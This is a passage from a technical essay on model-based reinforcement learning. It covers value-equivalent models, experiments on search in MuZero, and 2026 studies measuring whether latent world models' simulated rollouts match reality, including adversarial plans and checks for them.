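The definition shows where the two worlds come apart. Let $v$ be 1 at the middle position and 0 elsewhere. Stepping forward from the start gives 0.9 in both worlds. Now let $v$ be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. With the lamp off at the start, stepping forward gives 0 in the first world and 0.9 in the second. So the worlds are equivalent only as long as nobody asks about the lamp. Grimm and colleagues prove the general version: adding policies or functions can never enlarge the set of equivalent models,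 and if we add all of them, only a perfect model is left. (If the agent's network is too small to represent a perfect model, none is left.)

A second paper drops the arbitrary functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, ask only that the model give each policy its true value. This set of models generally does not shrink to a single perfect one, even when it has to match every policy. Suppose the state splits into two parts and the second never affects the value of the policies in question. A model can then give that second part any dynamics whatsoever. The lamp fits this description as long as the policies ignore it. (A policy of waiting whenever the lamp is on would get stuck in the second world, so its value does depend on the lamp.)

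"Proper Value Equivalence" proves that if a model gives every policy its true value, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss puts an upper bound on a model's error in these values. This helps explain why MuZero could plan so well with a model that was free to ignore much of the environment.

Value equivalence also has a practical benefit, because a small model trained to predict everything uses capacity on details that don't matter for planning. In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues collected data with random actions and fitted deliberately small models to it, some to predict the next state and others to be value equivalent. In two small test environments, a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, and the advantage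 was largest when the models were smallest.

This is a mixed result for verifying what a planner found out. Such a model can be relied on, at most, for true conclusions about reward. "Two steps forward reach the exit" can pass all four tests in either world. But if the lamp is a fire alarm, people may care about it a great deal, and they couldn't tell from a perfect record of collecting rewards that the model had left it out.

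### Longer searches in Go and in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how extra search after training affects play. In Go, they varied the search time per move for the trained versions of MuZero and AlphaZero. Both had trained with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds. With up to 10 seconds per move, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model. This is impressive because MuZero's model had been unrolled for only five steps at a time during training.

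The network's weights are the same whether it searches for 0.1 seconds or 10, so better representations or training data can't explain what the longer search adds. The value function is harder to rule out, because a longer search also uses it to evaluate more positions. However, the search reaches those positions only through the dynamics function, and if that function were badly wrong, the search would be evaluating positions that cannot arise. I read the Go result as good evidence that rollouts contribute something at decision time, although that contribution comes from the model and the value function together. The wins are also an independent check on the moves as a whole, but nobody checked a particular line of play that the search had found.

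The same test gave a different result in Atari. Across the 57 games, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, levelled off, and then dipped a little. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the prior had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. Either would produce a plateau, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which did. Search may have reached conclusions that were new until the prior learned them, or the model may have been too inaccurate to support many more good ones.

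Two further experiments examined search during training in Ms. Pacman. The first kept the network but replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly from experience and does no search. This agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The second trained MuZero with only six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once, and it still learned an effective policy. Such a small search can hardly work out long plans, so it must contribute something more modest to training.

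### Search as a teacher

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested the uses of search in MuZero more systematically. MuZero uses search to produce the targets that the policy prior learns to match, to pick moves during training, which determines what data the agent collects, and to pick moves in the final test. They built variants that use search for only some of these purposes and ran them on two Atari games, Minipacman (a simplified Pacman), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the level of an untrained network and 100% is the level of the full MuZero.

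| Variant | Deep search sets learning targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

The One-Step variant still uses the model to look one step ahead when it computes its targets, so it is a minimal planner rather than an agent with no model. The full MuZero scores about 53 points higher, and roughly 44 of those points remain when the agent does no search at test time. These differences are approximate because the scores are medians over different tasks. In a separate comparison on seven of the tasks, search at test time added 7.4 points, but only Go and Acrobot, a task in swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained much from it.

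In the Data row, search picks the moves during training, so the agent reaches different states and observes what happens there. Its later knowledge therefore comes partly from the environment. The rollouts help determine which observations it makes, which is useful but isn't the same as learning something without new observations. The Learn row is closer to that, since the search changes what the network learns from an experience. Even there, the result is no longer new by the time of the test, because the prior already includes it.

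When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two moves, the policy prior still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Much of the benefit in training therefore seems to come from comparing the next few actions. They conclude that many popular test environments, including Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning. If so, the small gain from search during testing is weak evidence against planning in general, and high scores in these environments are weak evidence for long chains of simulated reasoning.

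Training MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well made its model slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern stayed the same. This suggests that search's limited value is not due to value equivalence, which doesn't require the model to predict what the agent sees.

### When searching makes things worse

More search can also lower the score. With 625 simulations per move, the median result across tasks fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the model compound over longer rollouts. To see how much a better model would help, Hamrick and colleagues let the trained agents search with the real simulator. This helped a little in most tasks, by a median of about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but searching with the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent couldn't otherwise observe.

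The most revealing test replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly and ignores the policy prior. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, and the agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value. It did substantially worse than it would have by just following the prior. The same happened when the search used the real simulator.

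The real simulator's transitions are correct, so the error has to come from the value function. Hamrick and colleagues think that its estimates are worst for actions the prior would avoid, because the agent has little experience of what follows them. A search that treats all actions evenly often uses those estimates, some of which will be much too high, and so leads the agent to a new but false conclusion. The earlier example of the thousand candidate plans shows the same problem, with errors in the model instead of the value function.

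Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar mazes, by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, particularly for agents trained on few mazes, and scores declined only at 3,125 simulations. But scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, so even a perfect model could not make up for a prior and a value function that didn't fit those mazes.

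### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) found more encouraging results on a larger scale. The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 games with an endless supply of program-generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game and then played levels it had never seen.

A baseline Q-learning agent that shared MuZero's code and network architecture as far as possible scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible score. The same agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a five-step model like MuZero's but did not use it to plan. The full MuZero scored 0.50.

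About two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning appeared without any planning. Learning to predict had improved the network's representations, and these alone helped on new levels. At most, the remaining 0.05 can be credited to planning, and even that doesn't isolate the effect of simulation at decision time, because Anand and colleagues use "planning" for everything MuZero does with its model, including the training targets it takes from the search.

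Making the model predict more than rewards, values and policies produced larger gains. Training it to reconstruct the image raised the score to 0.57. Training its latent states to predict later latent states raised the score to 0.64, and training them to distinguish later states from unrelated ones raised it to 0.63. These additions barely helped with only 10 training levels and needed about 100 or more.

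To see what had changed, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to draw the game screen from MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder influence the network. In a maze game called Chaser, the decoder could recover the precise position of the player's character from the ordinary MuZero's latent state at the current moment, but not from the latent state five steps into a rollout. With the reconstruction loss, the position could still be recovered at five steps. Since the character's position is relevant to the reward, this suggests that learning from reward alone can miss information that the task requires. It also matters for checking, because nobody can read the agent's predicted route from latent states that no longer contain its position.

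New tasks were harder than new levels. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at unseen tasks, compared with 6.8% for Q-learning. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 17.7% and 10.8%. Here the extra prediction losses made little difference. When both agents could also practise the unseen tasks, MuZero did much better than Q-learning in the 10-task benchmark (94.1% against 80.1%) but slightly worse in the 45-task benchmark (76.7% against 78.1%).

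Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak transfer. A value-equivalent model may over-represent whatever mattered for the rewards it was trained on. The agent also has to discover what the new task rewards, which it can't learn from an accurate model of the physics. As in the example of the even-numbered lock code, the missing fact was never in the data.

### The learned model against the true one

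He et al. tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent, and whether it can support planning without relying on the rest of the network. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's network at many points during training. The environments were deterministic and fully observable, the setting MuZero's designers had in mind.

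Their measure of error leaves the value network out. From a real state, they took a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards the environment paid, $r$, with the rewards the model predicted, $\hat r$:

$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;-\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|.$$

To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce.

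They began with the easiest case, the policy that had collected the model's training data. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with the horizon, up to the longest they tested, 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the model for exactly these lengths, so the test used no horizon longer than those in training. Even so, the model was not fully value equivalent for the policy most represented in its training data.

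Next they looked at unfamiliar behaviour. At each sampled state, they ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences across environments and training steps.

Many unlikely sequences make little sense, so they ran a third test on policies worth evaluating. They took the model from one point in an agent's training and used it to evaluate the agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

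These results point to a problem with gaining new knowledge from rollouts. A conclusion is new relative to the prior when the search favours actions the agent would otherwise seldom take. The model is least reliable about those action sequences because the agent rarely tries them while gathering data, so the new conclusions are also the ones most likely to be wrong.

He and colleagues then tested planning itself and found that, in ordinary play, all three kinds of agent did substantially better with search than by sampling actions from the policy prior. To rule out the value network as the source of the gain, they removed it from the search and estimated each leaf's value by taking random actions inside the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, each guided either by the policy prior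 or by a uniform prior that favours no action. They call the search with the uniform prior free search.

Free search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than with the true model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior as a guide and enough simulations, search with the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true model did. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never outperformed the prior.

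In any search, the prior saves time by pointing to promising actions. He et al. suspected that in MuZero it also keeps the search away from places where the model is wrong. They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Under the uniform prior, the search strayed further from the agent's usual behaviour, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were larger. They speculate that the model may contribute to MuZero's success mainly by providing a more powerful representation of values and policies, with planning playing only a limited role.

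That speculation fits the intermediate agent on Procgen, but the failure of free search doesn't establish it. Random rollouts are a hard test of a learned model. In Lunar Lander they could run for 128 steps in a model trained on 10, whereas ordinary MuZero stops at a leaf and uses the value network to estimate the remaining return. The test shows that the model isn't sufficient for planning on its own, but not that it contributes nothing when combined with other components. The Go result, where MuZero kept both its prior and its value network, suggests that it does contribute.

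The guided searches in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander are also better evidence for planning than their modest gains and simple tasks suggest. The agent's weights were fixed, so representations and training data were the same with and without search. Both conditions had the same prior, and the value network was removed, so they differed only in the rollouts. Returns improved in the real environment, which supports the claim that the better choices were new relative to the prior and came from simulation.

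### Practice inside fixed recordings

When an agent gathers its own data, its search may help only by leading it to better experience. Dreamer 4, the 2025 version of Dreamer that obtained diamonds in Minecraft, avoids this problem because it was trained on recordings fixed in advance. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap compared it with agents that learned by imitating the same recordings, so any advantage over imitation has to come from using the same observations differently.

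The agent's advantage over pure imitation could come from the rollouts, the world model's latent states or the rewards. The policy builds on those latent states, and the Procgen results show how much they can help without any rollouts. One way to separate the two effects is to give an imitating agent the same latent states but no imagined practice. Rewards could matter because an imitator copies the players' mistakes along with their successes, whereas an agent that knows which outcomes are rewarded can favour the successes. It could do that by learning values directly from the recordings, without simulation. A comparison with pure imitation therefore can't separate the effect of the rollouts from that of the rewards.

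The design is strong on truth and verification because anyone can see a diamond in the actual game without having to trust the world model. But the diamond confirms a skill that the agent built up through long imagined practice, without identifying any one thing the agent found out.

### Goals that arrive after training

Planning at decision time has a clearer advantage when the goal is unknown until after training. PLDM, a 2025 system for planning with latent dynamics, learns its model from recordings that contain no rewards. Planning with this model improved results on tasks and layouts that were absent from the recordings. Anand and colleagues suspected that a value-equivalent model would struggle in this situation, since it keeps what mattered for the old rewards.

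The absence of rewards also rules out two of the usual rival explanations. There was no earlier task, so a value function learned for one can't explain the result, and a policy prior can't already contain the answer to a goal that nobody had set. If the layout is also new, the planner can't rely on a route remembered from the recordings. Of the designs discussed here, this one most directly supports the claim that a conclusion is both new and produced by the rollouts.

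Representations remain a possible confound. A planner with no value function has to score its rollouts some other way, typically by the distance between the final latent state and the goal's. If latent distances happen to match the number of steps between places, the agent could reach the goal just by moving to whichever neighbouring state is closest in latent space, so the latent space would be acting as a value function. Researchers could test for this by keeping the latent space and cutting the rollouts to a single step. If the agent must first move away from the goal to get round a wall, the one-step agent should get stuck, and an agent that relies on longer rollouts should not.

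## Measurements of simulated futures against real ones

To test whether an agent's simulated futures would come true, researchers carry out the same actions in the model and in the environment and compare the results. Comparing the agent with and without its rollouts shows only whether it needs them. Three preprints from 2026 compare model and environment on small simulated control tasks, where the simulator supplies the true state at every step. Their results for one model tested in all three appear at first to conflict.

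That model is LeWM, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026). It learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. An encoder turns each image into a latent state of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training reduces the squared distance between this estimate and the encoder's output for the real next image. With this objective alone, the encoder could give every image the same latent state, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. A second training term prevents this by spreading the latent states out into a Gaussian distribution.

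To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal as $z_g$ and searches for the actions that minimise

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted latent state after $H$ steps. LeWM has no policy prior or value function to make up for a bad rollout, so it is a good subject for these measurements.

### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what it would take for a model to get its environment right. Let $f$ be the true transition from one state to the next, $\hat f$ the model's version of it, and $r$ the map from a true state $s$ to its latent state. The model is faithful if

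$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$, and if $r$ never gives two different states the same latent state. The equation means that encoding a state and then predicting must give the same answer as acting and then encoding. The condition on $r$ means that the latent state loses nothing. The three-state model of the corridor with a lamp satisfies the equation, because the agent's position changes as predicted. But it isn't faithful, because "lamp on" and "lamp off" share a latent state.

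To test the equation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use a measure called latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They record an episode, start the model at its beginning, and feed it the recorded actions with no further observations. After $H$ steps they compare the predicted latent state $\hat z$ with $z$, the latent state that the encoder produces from what really happened. For one coordinate $j$ over $N$ episodes, the score is

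$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{N}(z_{e}^{(j)}-\hat z_{e}^{(j)})^2}{\sum_{e=1}^{N}(z_{e}^{(j)}-\bar z^{(j)})^2},$$

where $\bar z^{(j)}$ is the average over episodes. If the real values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 4, the squared errors add up to 1 and the spread to 2, so the score is 50%. LRC averages these scores and gives more weight to coordinates that vary more. Perfect prediction scores 100%, always guessing the average scores 0%, and worse predictions score below zero.

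The model's own encoder produces both sides of this comparison, so a model can score well even if its latent states omit much of the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to estimate the true positions and velocities from the latent states.

### High reward with poor rollouts

They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, doing the same with a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). They trained each system four times on camera images and four times on the true state. The test used 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions. These are the CartPole results ten steps ahead:

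| LRC at 10 steps | True state | Images | Images plus true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

High reward did not require good rollouts. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single image and the true velocities, earned a reward of 865 even though its LRC at 30 steps was only 5%. The version that received the true state earned 878. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of agents trained on reward can compensate for a poor dynamics model. The agent also receives new observations throughout the episode, so it never has to act on a 30-step prediction alone.

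On CartPole, LeWM's rollouts from images were accurate at ten steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it was given the true state. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so a model can be accurate for 30 steps and still not support a complete plan.

The probes helped locate the errors. Across the tasks, their error for positions was mostly 0 to 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, but for velocities it was 3 to 22%. The velocity error was higher for models trained on images than for those trained on states. A single image shows the angle of a pole but not how fast it is swinging, so the model has to infer the speed from several frames. Supplying the true velocities improved the rollouts of TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not DreamerV3, and it didn't reliably raise the reward.

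When LeWM received only one frame, its velocity error rose to 130% of the control's, but its LRC at ten steps was 79.4%. This is a good reason not to rely on LRC alone, since the latent states were fairly predictable but contained almost no information about speed.

Missing velocities were only part of the problem. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models the true CartPole state, scrambled with a reversible formula so that no information was lost. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three. This resembles Lombrozo's Roman numerals, where the information is present in a form that the next step can't use.

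The table isn't a fair ranking of the three systems, because half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random behaviour as the test, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from data that their own agents had gathered. He et al. found that MuZero's model is less accurate for actions its agent seldom takes. A similar effect may have lowered the scores of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both scored above 95% on the random episodes when they learned from the true state. The results are still strong enough to serve as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, which is how Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them.

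### Predicting what an action changes

A planner compares different actions from the same starting point, so it depends on the model's predictions of what each action changes. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measures these predictions directly. Let $q$ be a quantity that matters for the task, such as the speed of a running robot's torso. The effect of action $a$ on it is described by the operator

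$$(\mathcal K_a q)(x) = \mathbb E\left[q(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t=x,\ \mathrm{do}(A_t=a)\right],$$

which is the expected value of $q$ after someone sets the action to $a$ in state $x$. The model's own rollouts define a matching operator. Vakalis reads several such quantities from the predicted latent states with probes and calls the distance from the real outcomes the operator error.

She computed this error for five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body has to run fast. The rank correlation between operator error and the agent's return was −0.90, so ranking the models by error reverses their ranking by return, apart from one neighbouring pair. The error in predicted reward was between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five. The largest model had nearly the lowest reward error but the highest operator error, and its return collapsed. Five sizes from one training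 recipe on one task are too few for a general rule, but they show that a model can predict reward well and still make errors that matter for planning.

A high operator error can arise because the latent state lacks the quantity or because the model changes it wrongly. Vakalis separates these causes with a matched-intervention audit, which has three gates:

1. A probe must read the quantity from latent states of real situations that it was not trained on.
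2. The probe must also detect the real effects of the chosen actions when the encoder sees the real outcomes.
3. The model then predicts the outcome of the same actions from the same starting points, and Vakalis compares the predicted effects with the real ones.

If a model fails either of the first two gates, the audit gives no verdict on its predictions. At the third gate, a score of zero corresponds to guessing that the actions have no effect. The results, five steps ahead, were as follows:

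| Task and model | Reading the quantity ($R^2$) | Real effects ($R^2$) | Predicted effects ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWM (3 runs) | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed | about 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWM (3 runs) | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287, 0.367 |

On Cheetah, LeWM's latent states contained the torso speed, but its predictions of how actions change that speed were much worse than assuming no effect. The overall predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part that concerned torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

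A short calculation shows how bad that is. Let $\Delta$ be the real effects and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted ones, and suppose the two are uncorrelated and the predictions are $g$ times as large. Then

$$\sum(\hat\Delta-\Delta)^2 = \sum\hat\Delta^2 - 2\sum\hat\Delta\Delta + \sum\Delta^2 = (g^2+1)\sum\Delta^2.$$

Predicting no effect gives a squared error of $\sum\Delta^2$, so the model's score is $-g^2$. For $g$ between 1.7 and 2.6, the score ranges from −2.9 to −6.8, close to the range Vakalis measured.

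The pattern did not replicate in PreJEPA, a family of predictors built on a fixed, pretrained image encoder. None of its five runs did clearly worse than a guess of no effect, but none did much better, because their predicted effects were too close to zero. On Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, one of three LeWM runs showed the severe failure and the other two predicted part of the effect. So the severity of the failure depends on the model, the task and the random seed used in training.

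The Cheetah result is limited by a poor probe, which recovered only a small part of the real effects even when the encoder saw the real outcomes. The probe worked much better on Finger Spin, where most LeWM runs appeared to do less badly. Every run in the table predicted worse than the same probe did with access to the real outcome, but almost any learned model would do worse in that comparison.

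The audit is often inconclusive. In a separate test, three TD-MPC2 runs failed at the first two gates, so Vakalis could not assess their predictions. The method also requires returning to the same state to try another action, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the real world.

Latent states also make it harder to specify what an action does. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) built artificial systems whose true causes and effects were known, and used learned models to reject unsafe actions. On a scale where 0 is the safety violation rate with a perfect model and 1 is the rate when the planner ignores its actions' effects, a causal model that used the observed variables scored 0.25 on the smaller systems. The same design with learned latent variables scored 0.68, because setting a latent coordinate didn't correspond to setting the intended variable. Madapathi also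 withdraws the claim of a 36-fold safety improvement made in an earlier version of the preprint.

### Longer searches that find worse plans

LRC and the matched-intervention audit test a model on actions that researchers chose, but a planner chooses its own actions and may pick ones that the model gets wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its main case is DINO-WM, another latent model that plans towards a goal image. In the task, called Wall, the agent has to go through a door to get from one room to another.

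The planner searches with the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences in each iteration and building the next batch from the best 30. Tian and colleagues stopped the search after every iteration and executed its current plan from the original starting point. Over 148 problems, the share of successful plans peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, and to 0.28 when they extended the search to 60. Meanwhile, the model's predicted distance from the goal kept falling.

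Tian and colleagues measured how often a search ends in an adversarial plan, one that works only in the model. Among the problems that a planner had solved at some iteration, they counted those that its final plan failed. On Wall, this was 64 out of 122, or 52%. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. LeWM appeared in both groups, losing 47% on Reacher, 16% when moving a cube with a robot arm, and 8% on Push-T, which involves pushing a block into place.

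To see why this happens, write the predicted cost of a candidate as $\hat c = c + e$, where $c$ is its true cost and $e$ is the model's error. A low $\hat c$ can come from a low $c$ or from a large negative $e$, and selection by $\hat c$ rewards both equally. If costs and errors vary independently with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ and follow bell curves, then a candidate whose predicted cost is $d$ below average has a true cost that is on average only

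$$d\,\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

below average. Early in the search, the candidates differ greatly in true cost. With $\sigma_c^2=9$ and $\sigma_e^2=1$, 90% of the predicted advantage is real. Later, the candidates have become similar. If $\sigma_c^2$ has shrunk to 1 and the errors vary as before, only half of the advantage is real. Tian and colleagues measured this share on Wall by executing 50 candidates from an iteration. It was 85% at iteration 10 and 44% at iteration 20.

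Chance errors of this kind would only slow the improvement. Plans get worse when the errors are systematic, because improving the predicted result then leads the search towards actions that the model consistently misjudges. On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the systematic error to the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both relationships, so it predicted half the true change in position and led the search to actions that were too large. Its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same mistake. After further training on corrected positions, the planner succeeded on 82% of the problems.

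Signals computed from the model's predictions barely separated good plans from bad. Tian and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Chance gives 0.5. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task, and several measures of how unfamiliar the predicted states were scored at most 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked like the goal, so the failing plans would be expected to have such predictions too.

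Limiting actions to the range found in the training data cut the losses on Wall from 52% to 37% but left them at 16% on the cube task. Most of the individual actions on that task were already within the range, and the model's errors came from their sequence.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

The predicted end state reveals little about whether the prediction is accurate, but a plan's actions should also match the predicted movement. Tian and colleagues test this with what they call a round-trip check. They train a small network $g$ on pairs of real, encoded images to estimate which actions lead from one to the other. During planning, they apply $g$ to consecutive predicted states and compare its estimate with the planned actions.

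The models in these tests predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and many blocks lead to the same place. Moving right and then up ends where moving up and then right does, if nothing is in the way. The two states therefore can't reveal the individual actions, but on these tasks they do reveal the sum. If $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$, the mismatch for a plan of $H$ blocks is

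$$r(a) = \frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

instead of $\hat c(a)$ alone. The ratio of standard deviations puts cost and mismatch on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the actions in a planned block total 4 units to the right, but the two predicted states resemble real images that lie 2 units of action apart. The network returns 2, and the mismatch is $(2-4)^2=4$. A block whose predicted movement fits its actions has a mismatch near zero. The penalty only has to be larger for adversarial plans than for good ones, by enough to cancel the model's mistaken preference.

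On Wall, the check raised the success of the final plan from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%. At iteration 20, 80% of a predicted advantage was real with the check, compared with 44% without it. Success on the cube task rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

The check brought no significant gain on the six combinations that had lost few problems, and on Push-T with a third model, JEPA-WM, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Someone therefore has to execute plans in the environment first to find out whether a planner needs the check. The check is also not an independent test of a conclusion, because $g$ learns from the same recordings and uses the same encoder. It can expose a conflict between a plan and its predicted future, but it will miss an error that both share.

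### Disagreement between models as a warning

A more common warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. The models' predictions should agree where the data are plentiful, but will differ where the data are scarce. A planner can treat disagreement about a plan as a sign of error and avoid that plan.

Disagreement predicts error best close to the training data. Vakalis found that in PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.027 when they were random. This limits its usefulness in the search for new knowledge, because a plan that departs from the policy prior moves towards actions where the signal is weaker. Adding a penalty for distance from the training data helped in PreJEPA but made the ranking of errors slightly worse in TD-MPC2 and LeWM.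 Disagreement is also better at identifying bad rollouts than at locating the errors within them. For a robot's world model, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.605 overall, but 0.419 within rollouts.

In models like Dreamer's, ensemble disagreement can even fall as the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step rollouts on four simulated movement tasks, decoded the predicted body positions, and compared them with the simulator's. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon dropped to its usual level, while the error in body position kept increasing. They think the model draws rollouts towards familiar latent states, so the predicted body recovers from an odd position and starts moving normally even if the body in the simulator would not. They treat this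 explanation as tentative, and their evidence for it is partly visual. The rollouts also overestimated reward, possibly because familiar states tend to come from successful behaviour. A planner or policy that learns from such rollouts would then overestimate reward too, and ensemble disagreement would be too low to reveal the error.

Models trained on the same faulty data can also agree on the same mistake. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five models on Wall, success rose to only 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. A likely reason is that all five models had learned from the mislabelled positions.

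### Why the verdicts on LeWM differ

Maes and colleagues report that LeWM plans well on several tasks, that probes can read positions and angles from its latent states, and that its prediction error jumps when an object in a video teleports. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that ten-step rollouts on CartPole were accurate. On Cheetah, Vakalis found that LeWM's operator error was less than half that of TD-MPC2, but also that LeWM predicted the effects of actions less accurately than simply assuming they had no effect.

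Most of the conflict disappears once we separate predicting a future from predicting the difference an action makes. Suppose the torso speed after five steps has a variance of 100 across many episodes, of which the body's starting motion accounts for 98 and the choice among the tested actions for 2. Suppose also that a model predicts the first part perfectly, but its squared error on the effects of actions is five times what it would be if it predicted no effect. Its total squared error is $5 \times 2 = 10$, so its $R^2$ is 0.9 overall and −4 on the effects of actions. A planner compares actions from a single starting state, so the contribution of the starting motion is the same for every candidate, and only the effects of actions matter for its choice.

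These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the split for Cheetah, but they show that Vakalis's two results can both be right. The teleportation test is consistent with this, since a model can detect a gross violation of physics and still predict the small effect of a push incorrectly.

*LeHami* (2026), which proposes a rival model, finds that LeWM's 30-step predictions for a frictionless pendulum have about the right spread of velocities but no longer match the pendulum's actual motion. The predicted swing can drift out of step with the real one, so a rollout can be wrong even if it looks physically sensible at every moment.

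The remaining differences come from the tasks and the search. LeWM's final plans solved 82% of Push-T problems with no chance of correction during execution, so its rollouts can support true conclusions. On Reacher, its plans solved only 37%, while Maes and colleagues report 86% and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider got 81.5% in a reproduction. The studies used different problems, but the planning protocol probably also explains part of the gap, because the original method observes the environment and replans after executing part of each plan.

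### When replanning rescues a poor model

Replanning replaces the predicted state with one based on a real observation. Suppose each prediction step adds an error of $\varepsilon$, and the environment multiplies any existing error by $L$. Starting from an accurate state, the error after $K$ steps is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^K-1}{L-1}.$$

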